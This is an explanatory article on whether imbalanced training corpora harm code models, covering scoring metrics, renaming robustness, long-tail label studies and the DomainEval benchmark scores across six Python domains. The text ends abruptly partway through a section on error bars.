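# Training Data Diversity and the Robustness of Code Models

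## How code models learn from code, and what robustness means

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to write, complete, classify or explain programs. Its training corpus, the code and text it learns from, comes largely from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects. Some kinds of software are very common in these repositories, others are rare, and a few variable names recur in file after file, because nobody designed the repositories as a balanced sample of programming.

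This imbalance might cause two weaknesses in code models. They write good code in some fields of programming but poor code in others, and their answers can change after a small edit that doesn't affect what a program does, such as renaming a variable. To judge whether the corpus is the cause, we need to know how training works and how researchers score the results.

### Learning by prediction

A code model processes code as tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name. In next-token prediction, the model receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the objective as learning $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss. At one position, that loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability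 the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and rises to 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over the corpus.

A pattern that occurs a million times contributes a million terms to that average, while one that occurs ten times contributes ten. A model can still learn from rare patterns because badly predicted tokens carry a large loss, and it can also handle an unusual pattern by generalising from common ones that resemble it. The difference in frequency makes it plausible that models do worse on rare code, but it doesn't establish how much worse.

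Other models learn by filling gaps. CodeBERT (2020) has 125 million parameters. Its training hides about 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. Many generative models combine next-token prediction with fill-in-the-middle, in which the model receives the beginning and end of a file and produces the missing middle.

This first, broad phase is called pre-training. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, whose size can vary widely. A team that wants a bug detector may fine-tune on some thousands of functions labelled "defective" or "sound". Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made OpenAI's Codex by fine-tuning GPT language models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. Developers of current models usually add at least one more stage. Chang, Ho and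 colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, describe the common practice of releasing a "base" model, which continues or fills in text, alongside an "instruct" model, which is trained further on pairs of instructions and responses. Reinforcement learning may follow, in which a reward signal, such as one from human ratings, steers the model's outputs. "The training data" of a recent model therefore means several datasets, and one may fill or widen a gap in another.

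Interpreting evidence about a code model's robustness depends as much on what the model outputs as on how it learned. CodeBERT and its relatives mostly serve as classifiers or search tools, which take a function and return a label or a ranking. A generative model such as Codex writes programs. A coding agent is a generative model running in a loop with tools, so it can read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again. Renaming a variable can change a classifier's label but may not affect an agent's final result, because the agent can run the code and correct a first mistake. Findings about one of these systems therefore don't automatically carry over to the others.

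### Three ways in which a corpus can lack variety

In *Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that training data may cover domains, functionalities and identifiers unevenly. Distinguishing the three is useful because a corpus can be varied in one but not in another.

A programming domain is a kind of programming task, such as computation, networking or cryptography. (An application domain is a kind of product or industry, such as games or aerospace, and one product usually draws on several programming domains.) These two lines belong to different programming domains:

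```python
digest = hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()   # cryptography
sock.connect((host, 443))                   # networking
```

A functionality is the particular job that a piece of code does. Both lines below are numerical computation, so a count of domains would put them together, but programmers average prices far more often than they average compass bearings:

```python
avg = sum(prices) / len(prices)                              # mean of numbers
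avg = atan2(sum(map(sin, angles)), sum(map(cos, angles)))    # mean of angles
```

An identifier is a name that the programmer chose for a variable, function or class. Here domain and functionality stay fixed and only the name varies:

```python
for i in range(10): print(i)
for berth in range(10): print(berth)
```

In each case the distribution has a head, the frequent items, and a tail, the many items that each occur rarely.

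Programming language is a fourth axis, and its effect is hard to separate from that of domain because the two tend to be correlated. Operating-system kernels are mostly in C, and code that runs in web pages is mostly in JavaScript. If a model does badly on kernel code, the cause could be the domain or the language. DomainEval, a benchmark of six programming domains, avoids this problem by using only Python.

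"Imbalance" also has two easily confused meanings. It can mean skew, where some items are common and others rare, or a mismatch between the training set and real practice. She, Liu and colleagues (2023) say in *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence* that in code research, an unbalanced distribution usually means a mismatch. A corpus that is 60% web code is heavily skewed, but it matches its use if 60% of users' requests concern web code. That match doesn't help a developer who needs a kind of code that is rare in the corpus, such as code for an aerospace controller.

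Testing can also miss a mismatch between training data and real use. She et al. point out that a test set split off from the same collection as the training data has the same bias, so the score overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 80% of web tasks and 20% of all other tasks would score 74% on a test set that is 90% web tasks, but 50% on one that is half web tasks.

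### Scoring generated code

The most common score for generated programs is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. Chen and colleagues popularised it together with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because training data drawn from much of GitHub probably already includes solutions to published exercises.

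One could generate exactly $k$ programs per problem and note whether any passes, but that estimate jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ programs that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes $n = 5$ programs and $c = 2$ pass. For $k = 2$ there are $\binom{5}{2} = 10$ possible pairs, and $\binom{3}{2} = 3$ of them consist of two failures, so pass@2 is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. For $k = 1$ the formula gives $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$, the plain success rate. The tempting shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.4)^2$ yields 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

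The five programs in the illustration are too few for a real measurement; Chen and colleagues used $n = 200$. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the formula assumes the $n$ programs are independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and that $n$ is reasonably large relative to $k$. The paper criticizes the mistake of using the number of test cases as $n$, which breaks the first assumption. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, so two published values of pass@10 may not be comparable. A program that passes the tests can still be incorrect, since a test suite may miss a fault.

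Running programs takes test cases and a safe place to execute unknown code. Some researchers therefore compare the generated text with a reference solution. CodeBLEU, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed, adds up four such comparisons:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

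BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the overlap in short runs of tokens. The weighted version counts language keywords such as `return` more heavily. $\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}$ compares the programs' syntax trees, which represent their grammatical structure, after removing the leaves, which contain the names. $\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$ compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. Ren and colleagues give each part a weight of 0.25 in their worked examples.

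The data-flow part is useful because it can catch errors that BLEU and syntax-tree matching miss. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function for the mean of an array that ends in `return x` instead of `return y`. The function returns the wrong value, but its BLEU score is 95.47 and its syntax tree matches the reference completely.

But CodeBLEU doesn't run the code, so it misses other errors. For example, a program for a small circuit board might send its signal to pin 12 when the lamp is on pin 13. Its data flow and its syntax tree without the leaves are the same as in the correct program, and only one token in perhaps two hundred differs. The score therefore stays close to 100, even though the lamp doesn't light. *PCEval* (2026), a benchmark of programs for physical devices, gives wrong pin numbers as an example of a fault that CodeBLEU may barely penalise.

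The opposite failure matters even more for research on renaming. A correct program loses CodeBLEU points if it solves the problem differently or merely uses other names. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the two programs differ only in whether a local variable is called `c` or `d`. They report a CodeBLEU of 88.04 in the text and 83.97 in the figure caption, but say a human expert would award 100. If a change to the prompt leads a model to write the same program with new names, CodeBLEU falls even though the program works just as well, so a fall in pass@k is much better evidence of damage.

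### Two senses of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for two properties. One is performing consistently across domains, so that a model writes cryptographic code about as well as it writes code for sorting lists. The other is giving the same answer when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

How steadily a code model performs across domains depends largely on how well it handles distribution shift, the difference between its training data and the data it is used on. *GenCode* (2024) calls performance under such shifts natural robustness, and the shifts it covers include code that does the same job but was written by different programmers. A domain that is very rare in the training data is an extreme case, because nearly all of its code is unlike the code the model was trained on.

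The other sense depends on the notion of a semantics-preserving change, an edit that leaves what a program computes unchanged. Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, give the formal idea: two programs are observationally equivalent if every sequence of inputs yields the same sequence of outputs from both. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so researchers rely on edits that are safe by construction. Consistent renaming is the simplest. Before:

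```python
def mean(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    return total / len(values)
```

After:

```python
def mean(values):
    fern = 0
    for kite in values:
        fern += kite
    return fern / len(values)
```

Python treats the two alike. The renaming must be consistent, though, because changing `total` to `fern` in only the second line makes the function crash. *Source Code Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Zhuo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains that tools for such edits first parse the program into a syntax tree to find every use of a name. Swapping words as one would in an English sentence can leave code that no longer compiles.

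*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review, describes robustness as performance that stays both constant and correct. Correctness is included because a classifier that calls every function "sound" is perfectly stable but useless. A generative model can write two differently worded programs that are both right, so the sensible check is whether the new program still passes its tests rather than whether its text is the same.

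Measured robustness depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the edit. A fixed perturbation test applies a rule chosen in advance, ideally a natural perturbation, meaning one that a human developer would find ordinary. An attack tries many edits and keeps one that turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and the result is called an adversarial example. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs for which the attack finds such an edit. Suppose each new variable name has a 1% chance of flipping the answer, independently of the others. A test that tries one name then causes an error 1% of the time, while an attack that can try 100 names on the same model succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. A high attack success rate therefore shows that harmful names exist, but it is weak evidence of how often a programmer would choose one.

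Researchers also disagree about which edits are fair. Renaming a running sum from `total` to `fern` doesn't change what the program does, but readers can no longer tell from the name what the variable holds. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) reports an argument that adversarial examples should also preserve what the code means to human readers. ALERT, an attack that searches for plausible variable names, applies this idea.

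### The hypothesis, and what would count for or against it

Wang and colleagues write that training data often lacks diversity, which can lead to inconsistent performance across domains and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Their paper proposes an auditing framework but reports no experiment testing this claim, and they call the links between data and behaviour "initial". Interpreted as a causal claim, it means that a model gets little practice on domains, tasks and names that are rare in its training corpus. The model therefore writes worse code in the rare domains and relies on familiar names as cues, so an unfamiliar name can change its output. Either the claim about domains or the claim about names could be true without the other.

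If models score low on domains that are scarce in the training corpus, that only weakly supports the hypothesis that scarcity causes the low scores, because rare domains may also be harder. Cryptographic code, for example, would be difficult even if GitHub were full of it. A training experiment can separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same amount of data with the same settings and changing only the mix of domains. If scores on a scarce domain improve when its share rises, scarcity was at least part of the cause. If they don't improve, or if models already do well on material that the corpus barely contains, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

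Comparing rare and common replacement names helps show why renaming harms a model's performance. If rarity is the cause, `fern` should do more harm than `result`, which is common in any corpus. If both do equal harm, the more likely explanation is that the model has learned that names describe what code does, so misleading names cause errors. A model trained on a perfectly balanced corpus would learn this too, because programmers choose names for their meaning.

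Training on renamed code may make a model stable because the new examples directly teach it to disregard names, regardless of what the original corpus lacked. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that a gap in the original corpus caused the instability.

*Bridging Generation and Training*, a review of 114 papers by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists several contributors to defective code besides training data: model architecture, optimisation and alignment, prompts, and the method of sampling outputs. The review adds that few studies isolate one property of a dataset while holding the model and its use constant, and that outsiders can't reliably trace an output to its source when developers don't disclose their training data.

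## How uneven code collections are, and how models fare on rare material

If we sort a training corpus into domains, the average loss that training lowers is

$$L = \sum_d w_d L_d$$

where $w_d$ is a domain's share of the tokens and $L_d$ is the model's average loss on that domain. Suppose web code makes up 60% of a corpus, system software 4% and everything else 36%. The losses are 1.0 on web code, 2.0 on system software and 1.0 on the rest, so the average is 1.04. Halving the loss on system software would lower the average by 0.04. So would cutting the loss on web code by less than 7%, from 1.0 to about 0.93. A model that can't do both gains as much from a slight improvement on web code as from a huge one on system software. Matsuda, Machida and Lo (2026), in *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation*, make this argument about API methods, the ready-made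 functions that a software library offers. They write that minimising average error biases a model towards the common methods.

A domain's share of the training data affects how well a model learns it only when domains compete for limited capacity, or when training ends before the model has learned the rare material. With parameters and training time to spare, a model reaches the lowest average loss by getting every domain's loss as low as possible, so the shares stop mattering. Models may also do poorly on rare code because a few dozen examples may not contain enough information to learn from. Giving rare code more weight in the loss helps when domains compete, but it can't supply information that the examples lack.

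A small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of code. The training corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) has about 10.6 trillion tokens, so a domain with 4% of them would have about 424 billion. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 functions, 4% is only 200.

Skills shared with more common code can also make up for a kind of code's small share of the training data. Web code and system software both use loops, error handling and functions that use other functions' results, so training on one gives some practice for the other. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, trained existing models further on 968 Python repositories, hiding whole functions for the model to fill in, and then trained them as coding agents. A 14-billion-parameter model given both stages scored 3.9 points higher on τ-bench and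 2.4 points higher on BFCL than one given only the agent training. Both benchmarks test the use of external tools, but the Python corpus contained no tool-use data. This is only modest evidence for transfer, because the scores stayed low, at 7.3% and 18.2%. The training examples also included explanations written by another model, Gemini-3-Flash, so the gain may not come from the code alone.

### What published collections contain

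In *Automatically Categorising GitHub Repositories by Application Domain*, Zanartu, Treude and colleagues (2022) count repositories by application domain. They started from 5,000 popular repositories that other researchers had labelled by hand in 2016 and removed 52 that were no longer maintained.

| Application domain | Examples | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web libraries and frameworks | Bootstrap, AngularJS | 1,522 | 31% |
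| Non-web libraries and frameworks | Guava, Fresco | 1,429 | 29% |
| Software tools | Homebrew, Git | 963 | 19% |
| Application software | WordPress, Brackets | 428 | 9% |
| Documentation | tutorials, sample code | 427 | 9% |
| System software | Linux, MongoDB | 179 | 4% |

System software is the rarest class, at 4% of repositories, but models train on tokens, and this table counts Linux the same as a small web plug-in. System-software projects had the most contributors, an average of 147 against 83 for web libraries, which suggests that they are larger. Their share of tokens could be well above 4%. The sample also leaves out the unpopular projects that make up most of GitHub. Zanartu and colleagues built a classifier that assigns popular repositories to five domains with at least 70% precision. Researchers could use it to estimate the shares in a whole corpus, though with many errors.

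*Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes a training set of about two million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 12 languages. Python accounts for 22% of its 17.67 billion tokens, Go and C++ for 13% each, and PHP, the rarest language, for 2%. These shares depend on the unit counted, since C++ makes up 13% of the tokens but less than 8% of the pull requests.

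The order of languages by share can reverse from one collection to another. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial code, includes a training set drawn from 1,024 repositories in which PHP accounts for 44.8% and Python for 5.1%. Anyone claiming that models have had little training in some language therefore needs to name the corpus.

We can't infer a corpus's domain shares from its language shares either. Knowing how much C it contains, for example, doesn't tell us how much of it is system software. Language and domain are correlated, as *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of instruction files for the Cursor coding assistant, also notes, but one doesn't determine the other. In Zanartu and colleagues' sample, a system-software repository uses ten languages on average and a web library uses three.

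No large training corpus appears to come with published shares by domain or by identifier. Documentation tends to cover size, language and source type:

- Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* has more than 110 terabytes of code from 224 million GitHub repositories in 770 languages. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* gives its cutoff as August 7, 2025.
- *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports 619 languages for the previous version.
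- *Common Corpus* (2025) takes 283 billion tokens of code from the first two versions of The Stack and lists the most common languages.
- The Mellum2 corpus has three broad categories: web and general knowledge, source code, and mathematics.

The full version of The Stack v3 keeps near-duplicates and a record of every excluded file, so outsiders could in principle measure the domains and how filtering changes them.

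Smaller collections give slightly more information about what their code is for. Wang, Liang and colleagues break their 968 repositories down by topic, but they found the candidates with ten topic searches, so the balance partly reflects what they searched for. *CoRNStack* (2024), a dataset for training code search, describes the functionality of 100,000 sampled items. Most fall into eight groups, including data sorting, configuration, graphics and mathematical operations, but the description doesn't give each group's share. *From Where Words Come* (2026) counts how many repositories and languages contain each fragment that a tokenizer learns to treat as one unit. It relates those counts to under-trained tokens, which appeared too rarely in training for a model to learn them properly. The counts help find odd tokens, but a variable name can be rare even when it consists of several common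 fragments.

For the large corpora, the claim that some domains and names are scarce is mostly inferred from GitHub. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't provide the share of a corpus that each domain or name makes up, so we can't compare those shares with a model's scores.

### Scores on frequent and rare labels

Much of the earlier research on imbalance in code data looked at two labels, such as vulnerable and safe code, and found that balancing the data can backfire. She et al. describe vulnerability detectors that reached F1 scores above 90% on balanced datasets, where F1 combines the share of real faults found with the share of alarms that are correct. On a realistic dataset with only 6% vulnerable code, F1 fell to 18.47% even though the model still found 91% of the faults. Those figures imply that only about one alarm in ten was correct.

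In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied datasets with many more labels. They tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 (a related model that can also generate code) and one specialised system for each of three tasks.

In API sequence recommendation, the model receives a Java method's description, its declaration and its first three lines, and must list the API calls that come next. The dataset contains 99,317 different APIs, and the 213 most frequent account for half of the samples. In code revision, the model receives submitted code with a reviewer's comment and writes the improved version. Zhou and colleagues treat each small edit, such as deleting the word `public`, as a label, and 272 of the 42,825 labels account for half of the samples. In vulnerability type prediction, the model sorts a security patch into one of 113 types, six of which cover half of the patches. The other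 107 still matter, since they include 14 of the 25 most dangerous types on a 2022 list.

To measure the skew they use the Gini coefficient, which can be written as

$$G = \frac{D}{2m}$$

where $m$ is the average number of samples per label. $D$ is the average difference in sample count between two labels drawn at random, where the same label may be drawn twice. The coefficient is 0 when all labels are equally common and approaches 1 when one label has nearly everything. Four labels with counts of 97, 1, 1 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.72. The three code datasets score 0.907, 0.932 and 0.777, while four well-known image datasets with long tails range from 0.524 to 0.825.

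Zhou and colleagues then sorted the test samples by label frequency and split them into two equal halves, head and tail. Each patch has only one label, but a sequence of API calls has several, so they scored each sequence by summing $1/\text{frequency}$ over its labels and put the higher-scoring half in the tail. The table below gives accuracy for vulnerability types and, for the other two tasks, the percentage of outputs that exactly match the reference.

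| Task | Model | Head | Tail | Head above tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API sequences | MulaRec | 52.0 | 40.0 | 30.0% |
| API sequences | CodeBERT | 46.6 | 30.4 | 53.3% |
| API sequences | CodeT5 | 51.5 | 38.8 | 32.7% |
| Code revision | T5-Review | 14.1 | 4.1 | 243.9% |
| Code revision | CodeBERT | 17.7 | 5.0 | 254.0% |
| Code revision | CodeT5 | 24.6 | 8.1 | 203.7% |
| Vulnerability type | TreeVul | 87.0 | 60.6 | 43.6% |
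| Vulnerability type | CodeBERT | 82.8 | 59.4 | 39.4% |
| Vulnerability type | CodeT5 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 60.9% |

The abstract says that models do "between 30.0% and 254.0% worse" on rare labels, which can't be literally right, since no score can fall by more than 100%. The percentages show how far the head score is above the tail score. Measured as a drop from the head score, CodeBERT's tail score on code revision is 72% lower, and MulaRec's tail score is 23% lower. The largest percentages come from code revision, where every model does badly. In percentage points, the widest gap is CodeT5's on vulnerability types, at 30.9.

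Models also do worse on rarer material when the data is divided more finely. When the API test set was split into ten groups by frequency, most models matched more than 65% of the sequences in the most frequent group and between 12% and 25% in the rarest. For vulnerability types, accuracy dropped abruptly rather than gradually, from 80–98% on the most frequent 40% of the data to 31–73% on the rest.

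In one of the paper's examples, MulaRec had to produce a sequence that included `Reader.read`, `System.arraycopy` and `String.copyValueOf`. It got right the first two, which have 426 and 6,205 samples in the dataset. In place of `String.copyValueOf`, which has 47, it wrote the ordinary `String` constructor, which has 5,046. The model seems to have fallen back on what it had seen more often, but its version may well have worked, because both calls can turn an array of characters into a string in Java. Exact match counts it as an error either way, so part of the measured gap may reflect a preference for the common way of writing something rather than an inability to write correct code.

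The scoring rule for sequences also probably puts longer sequences in the tail half, because they have more terms in their sums and more chances to include a rare call. Longer sequences are harder to match exactly, whatever their frequency, so length may explain part of the gap. The vulnerability results avoid this problem because each patch has a single label, which makes them better evidence of a gap.

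Zhou and colleagues also tried to close the gap, which partly tests the average-loss argument. Focal Loss, a method from image recognition, increases the loss on samples where the model has low confidence. It lowered every score on both generation tasks, including the tail scores, by as much as 9.2 points. A second method, LTR, trains the model normally, then adjusts the classifier with more weight on rare classes. It suits only the classification task, where it raised tail accuracy by 0.6 to 3.8 points. With LTR, TreeVul's gap between head and tail narrowed from 26.4 points to 25.8. If low weight in the average were the main problem, adding weight should have helped much more. LTR adds the weight only after the model has learned its features, so this result doesn't rule out competition earlier in training, but it does suggest that too few examples, or harder ones, are the more likely explanation.

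These results no longer reflect what models can do. CodeBERT dates from 2020, and the scores are weak evidence of how often a current model picks the wrong API.

### Refusing to answer on rare API methods

Matsuda and colleagues use the same small models and the API dataset from *The Devil is in the Tails* for a system that declines to answer when its answer is likely to be wrong. First, a classifier predicts whether a request will need rare methods, with about 86% accuracy, and the system rejects requests predicted to need them. Several models then answer the remaining requests independently. The system can discard answers that contain rare methods, and it returns a sequence only if a majority of the models agree on it.

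The best three-model version rejects 80.7% of requests and is right on 83.8% of those it answers. The best single model, MulaRec, answers every request and is right on 46.3%. Out of 1,000 requests, the three-model version would return about 162 correct answers and 31 wrong ones, while MulaRec would return 463 correct answers and 537 wrong ones. By Matsuda and colleagues' own measure, 32.2% of the rejected requests, or about 260 of the 1,000, would have had a correct answer, which is more than the 162 correct answers the system returns. With five models and no filter on rare methods, the system rejects 69.0% of requests and is right on 83.1% of those it answers, which raises the number of correct answers to about 258.

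Rejecting requests that seem to need rare methods removes 51.6% of all requests but raises MulaRec's success rate only from 46.3% to 52.2%, so MulaRec was right on about 41% of the rejected requests. Most of the improvement comes from requiring the models to agree, which makes agreement a much better guide to a correct answer here than frequency.

### Which languages and libraries models choose

Imbalance can also affect what a model writes when several answers would be correct. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight general and code-specific models with prompts that left the choice of library or language open. The models were released between 2022 and 2024 and include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-Coder.

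One study tested which languages models choose by giving them programming exercises from six datasets, leaving out any that named a language. Each model answered each exercise three times. Depending on the model, between 90% and 97% of the exercises got at least one answer in Python, and no other language exceeded about 10%. The study then asked the models for the initial code of five projects for which it considered Python a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust.

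The library test used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't mention the library in the reference solution. NumPy, a library for numerical computing, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. For some models, the reference solution didn't use NumPy in up to 45% of the tasks where they imported it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged this, but Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they varied the instruction. When they asked for a web server, 88% of responses used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer alternative that is gaining popularity faster.

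They also found that each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries, and they interpret this low number as a lack of diversity. This is weak evidence, because the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34.

Twist and colleagues argue that the models favour Python more than an even sample of GitHub would explain, and suspect that developers favour it when they assemble the corpus or in later training. The pull-request corpus fits this argument, since Python makes up only 22% of its tokens. The four OpenAI and Anthropic models used Python for 90% or more of the exercises even at a temperature of 1.0, where outputs follow the model's own probabilities. Those probabilities must therefore strongly favour Python for this kind of prompt, rather than giving it a modest lead that is exaggerated by always picking the most likely option. That could come from later training, or from short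 exercises on the web often having Python solutions.

A model can also recommend one language and use another. When Twist and colleagues asked models which language would best suit each project, only 7 of 40 top recommendations matched the language the model used most for that project. The models often ranked Python low, or left it out, and then wrote Python. So they had learned that other languages fit these projects better, and a strong default, rather than lack of exposure to that fact, can explain the choice.

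Newer models may behave differently, and so may coding agents. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that agents working in existing repositories use a wider range of libraries, which makes sense because the project's files already show its dependencies.

### Rarity, difficulty and age

These studies find that models do worse on rare material and choose it less often. The findings are correlational, and there are good reasons to doubt that frequency alone explains them.

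Accuracy can differ widely between items that are about equally rare, so frequency alone doesn't determine how well a model does. In the vulnerability data, TreeVul reached 11.1% accuracy on a type that makes up 1.3% of the patches and 42.8% on one that makes up 1.1%. These percentages appear to be one patch out of nine and three out of seven, so this pair proves little by itself. In a similar example from Matsuda and colleagues, `Random.nextFloat` occurs only five times in their illustrative profile, yet two of the models got it right all three times they suggested it. `String.equals` occurs 208 times, but the same two models were right in only 43% and 53% of their suggestions. This is probably because a request for a random decimal number almost names the method, while `String.equals` could appear in nearly any program.

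Rare material is more often harder than easier. Specialised methods tend to be rare because few programs need them, and using them correctly may take knowledge that the surrounding code doesn't reveal. Simple classifiers such as logistic regression also score lower on rare vulnerability types than on frequent ones (40.7% against 60.0%). This doesn't show that the rare types are harder, because these classifiers are also trained to minimise average error.

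A library's age makes the effect of rarity harder to isolate. New libraries have had less time to accumulate code, and some models' training data ends before those libraries became popular. GPT-3.5-turbo's ends in September 2021. In Twist and colleagues' tests, the models never used Polars, which appeared in 2020, but used pandas, from 2010, in 58% of tasks. Age doesn't fully explain the models' choices, though. Celery dates from 2009 and has more stars on GitHub than Dask, from 2015, yet the models used Dask in 52% of their distributed-computing projects and Celery in 0.4%. Third-party libraries are often both rarer and newer than the ones that come with a language, so it is hard to tell whether rarity or newness causes models' failures with them.

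The data that researchers counted also differs from the data that models learned from. Zhou and colleagues counted labels in the fine-tuning datasets, but CodeBERT and CodeT5 had already learned from a much larger body of code, where an API that is rare in the fine-tuning set may be common. Twist and colleagues couldn't count anything in the training data, because developers rarely disclose it. Experiments that vary the mix of languages in training avoid this problem, because the researchers set each language's share themselves.

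## The same models tested on six kinds of Python programming

In *DOMAINEVAL*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the same 12 models on all of DomainEval, a benchmark of 2,454 Python tasks in six programming domains. On average, the models solved 82% of the computation tasks but only 33% of the cryptography tasks. This is close to a fair comparison of domains, which would change only the kind of task and keep the models, the programming language and the scoring fixed.

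### How DomainEval gets its tasks

Zhu and colleagues built the tasks automatically from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. The conference version of the paper (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists 91 repositories, with 11 to 19 per domain. They include NumPy and pandas for computation, pycryptodome for cryptography, Django for networking, Matplotlib for visualization and, for system code, psutil, which reports on memory and running processes. The sixth domain, "basic operation", covers everyday jobs such as handling dates and text.

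To find functions that already have tests, a program then picks out code with "test" in its name and at least one `assert` statement, which raises an error if a condition is false. It traces each function call in that code back to the file that defines the function, which matches each function with the tests that use it. The final 2,454 functions have 5,892 tests, an average of 2.4 each, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval. With so few tests, more wrong programs will pass, especially since a test may call a function without checking its result closely.

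The benchmark includes only functions that run in the test environment, have between 3 and 100 lines, and contain none of 36 banned strings. Zhu and colleagues ban these strings to protect the machine that runs the code, but the list includes `open(`, `.read(`, `.write(` and `os.path.`, so it removes most ordinary file handling. The system tasks therefore leave out some of the most common system code, and the system score may be a poor measure of how well models write it.

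Finally, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, one of the 12 tested models, reads each function and writes a description of its purpose, inputs and outputs. The tested model receives this description and the surrounding code, and has to fill in the function's masked body. For example, one task uses a function from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, that computes the commutator of two expressions, $AB - BA$. One of its tests checks that the commutator of an expression with itself is zero. Since the process is automatic, a vague description counts against the tested model, and descriptions may be vaguer in some domains than in others.

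The domain labels are also rough, because each function takes the domain of its repository. The cryptography repositories include freqtrade, a program for trading cryptocurrencies, and one of the cryptography functions is called `socket_any_family`, which sounds like networking. (DomainCodeBench, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Code for Different Application Domains?*, covers application domains instead.)

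### Scores by domain

For pass@1, each model wrote one program per task at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Domain | Tasks | Average of 12 models | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-2-13b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1,705 | 82.44 | 90.38 | 80.94 |
| Network | 256 | 61.56 | 70.31 | 53.12 |
| Basic operation | 107 | 59.27 | 69.16 | 44.86 |
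| Visualization | 186 | 46.69 | 59.68 | 34.95 |
| System | 100 | 37.50 | 51.00 | 19.00 |
| Cryptography | 100 | 33.08 | 43.00 | 12.00 |
| Mean of the six domains | | 53.42 | 63.92 | 40.81 |

All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show how current models perform. Zhu and colleagues opened a public leaderboard, but results for newer models are hard to find.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest mean score and Llama-2-13b-chat the lowest. Their scores differ by less than 10 points on computation and by 31 on cryptography. The order of the domains is similar for all the models. Computation was the best domain for every model, and cryptography was the worst for ten. CodeQwen1.5-7B scored the same on cryptography and system code, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7b did slightly worse on system code than on cryptography.

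The mean in the last row gives each domain equal weight. Across all tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 2,000 of 2,454, or 81.5%, but computation makes up 69% of the benchmark, so this total obscures how badly the model does on cryptography.

Zhu and colleagues also gave each model five attempts per task, which raised the average score from 53.42% to 59.60%. The spread across domains, measured by the standard deviation of a model's six scores, fell only slightly, from 18.33 points to 17.72 on average. They warn that more samples may increase the bias towards some domains, but the spread grew for only four of the 12 models, by at most 0.65 points.

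Extra attempts reduced the share of unsolved tasks by 35% in computation but by only 11% in cryptography. So bad luck on a single attempt doesn't explain most of the cryptography failures. Five attempts are still a weak test of what a model can do, because Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, at which a model's answers tend to be similar. They also generated only five programs per task, so their pass@5 estimates are noisy.

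### Which gaps are larger than chance

A model's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and 100 tasks is a small number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

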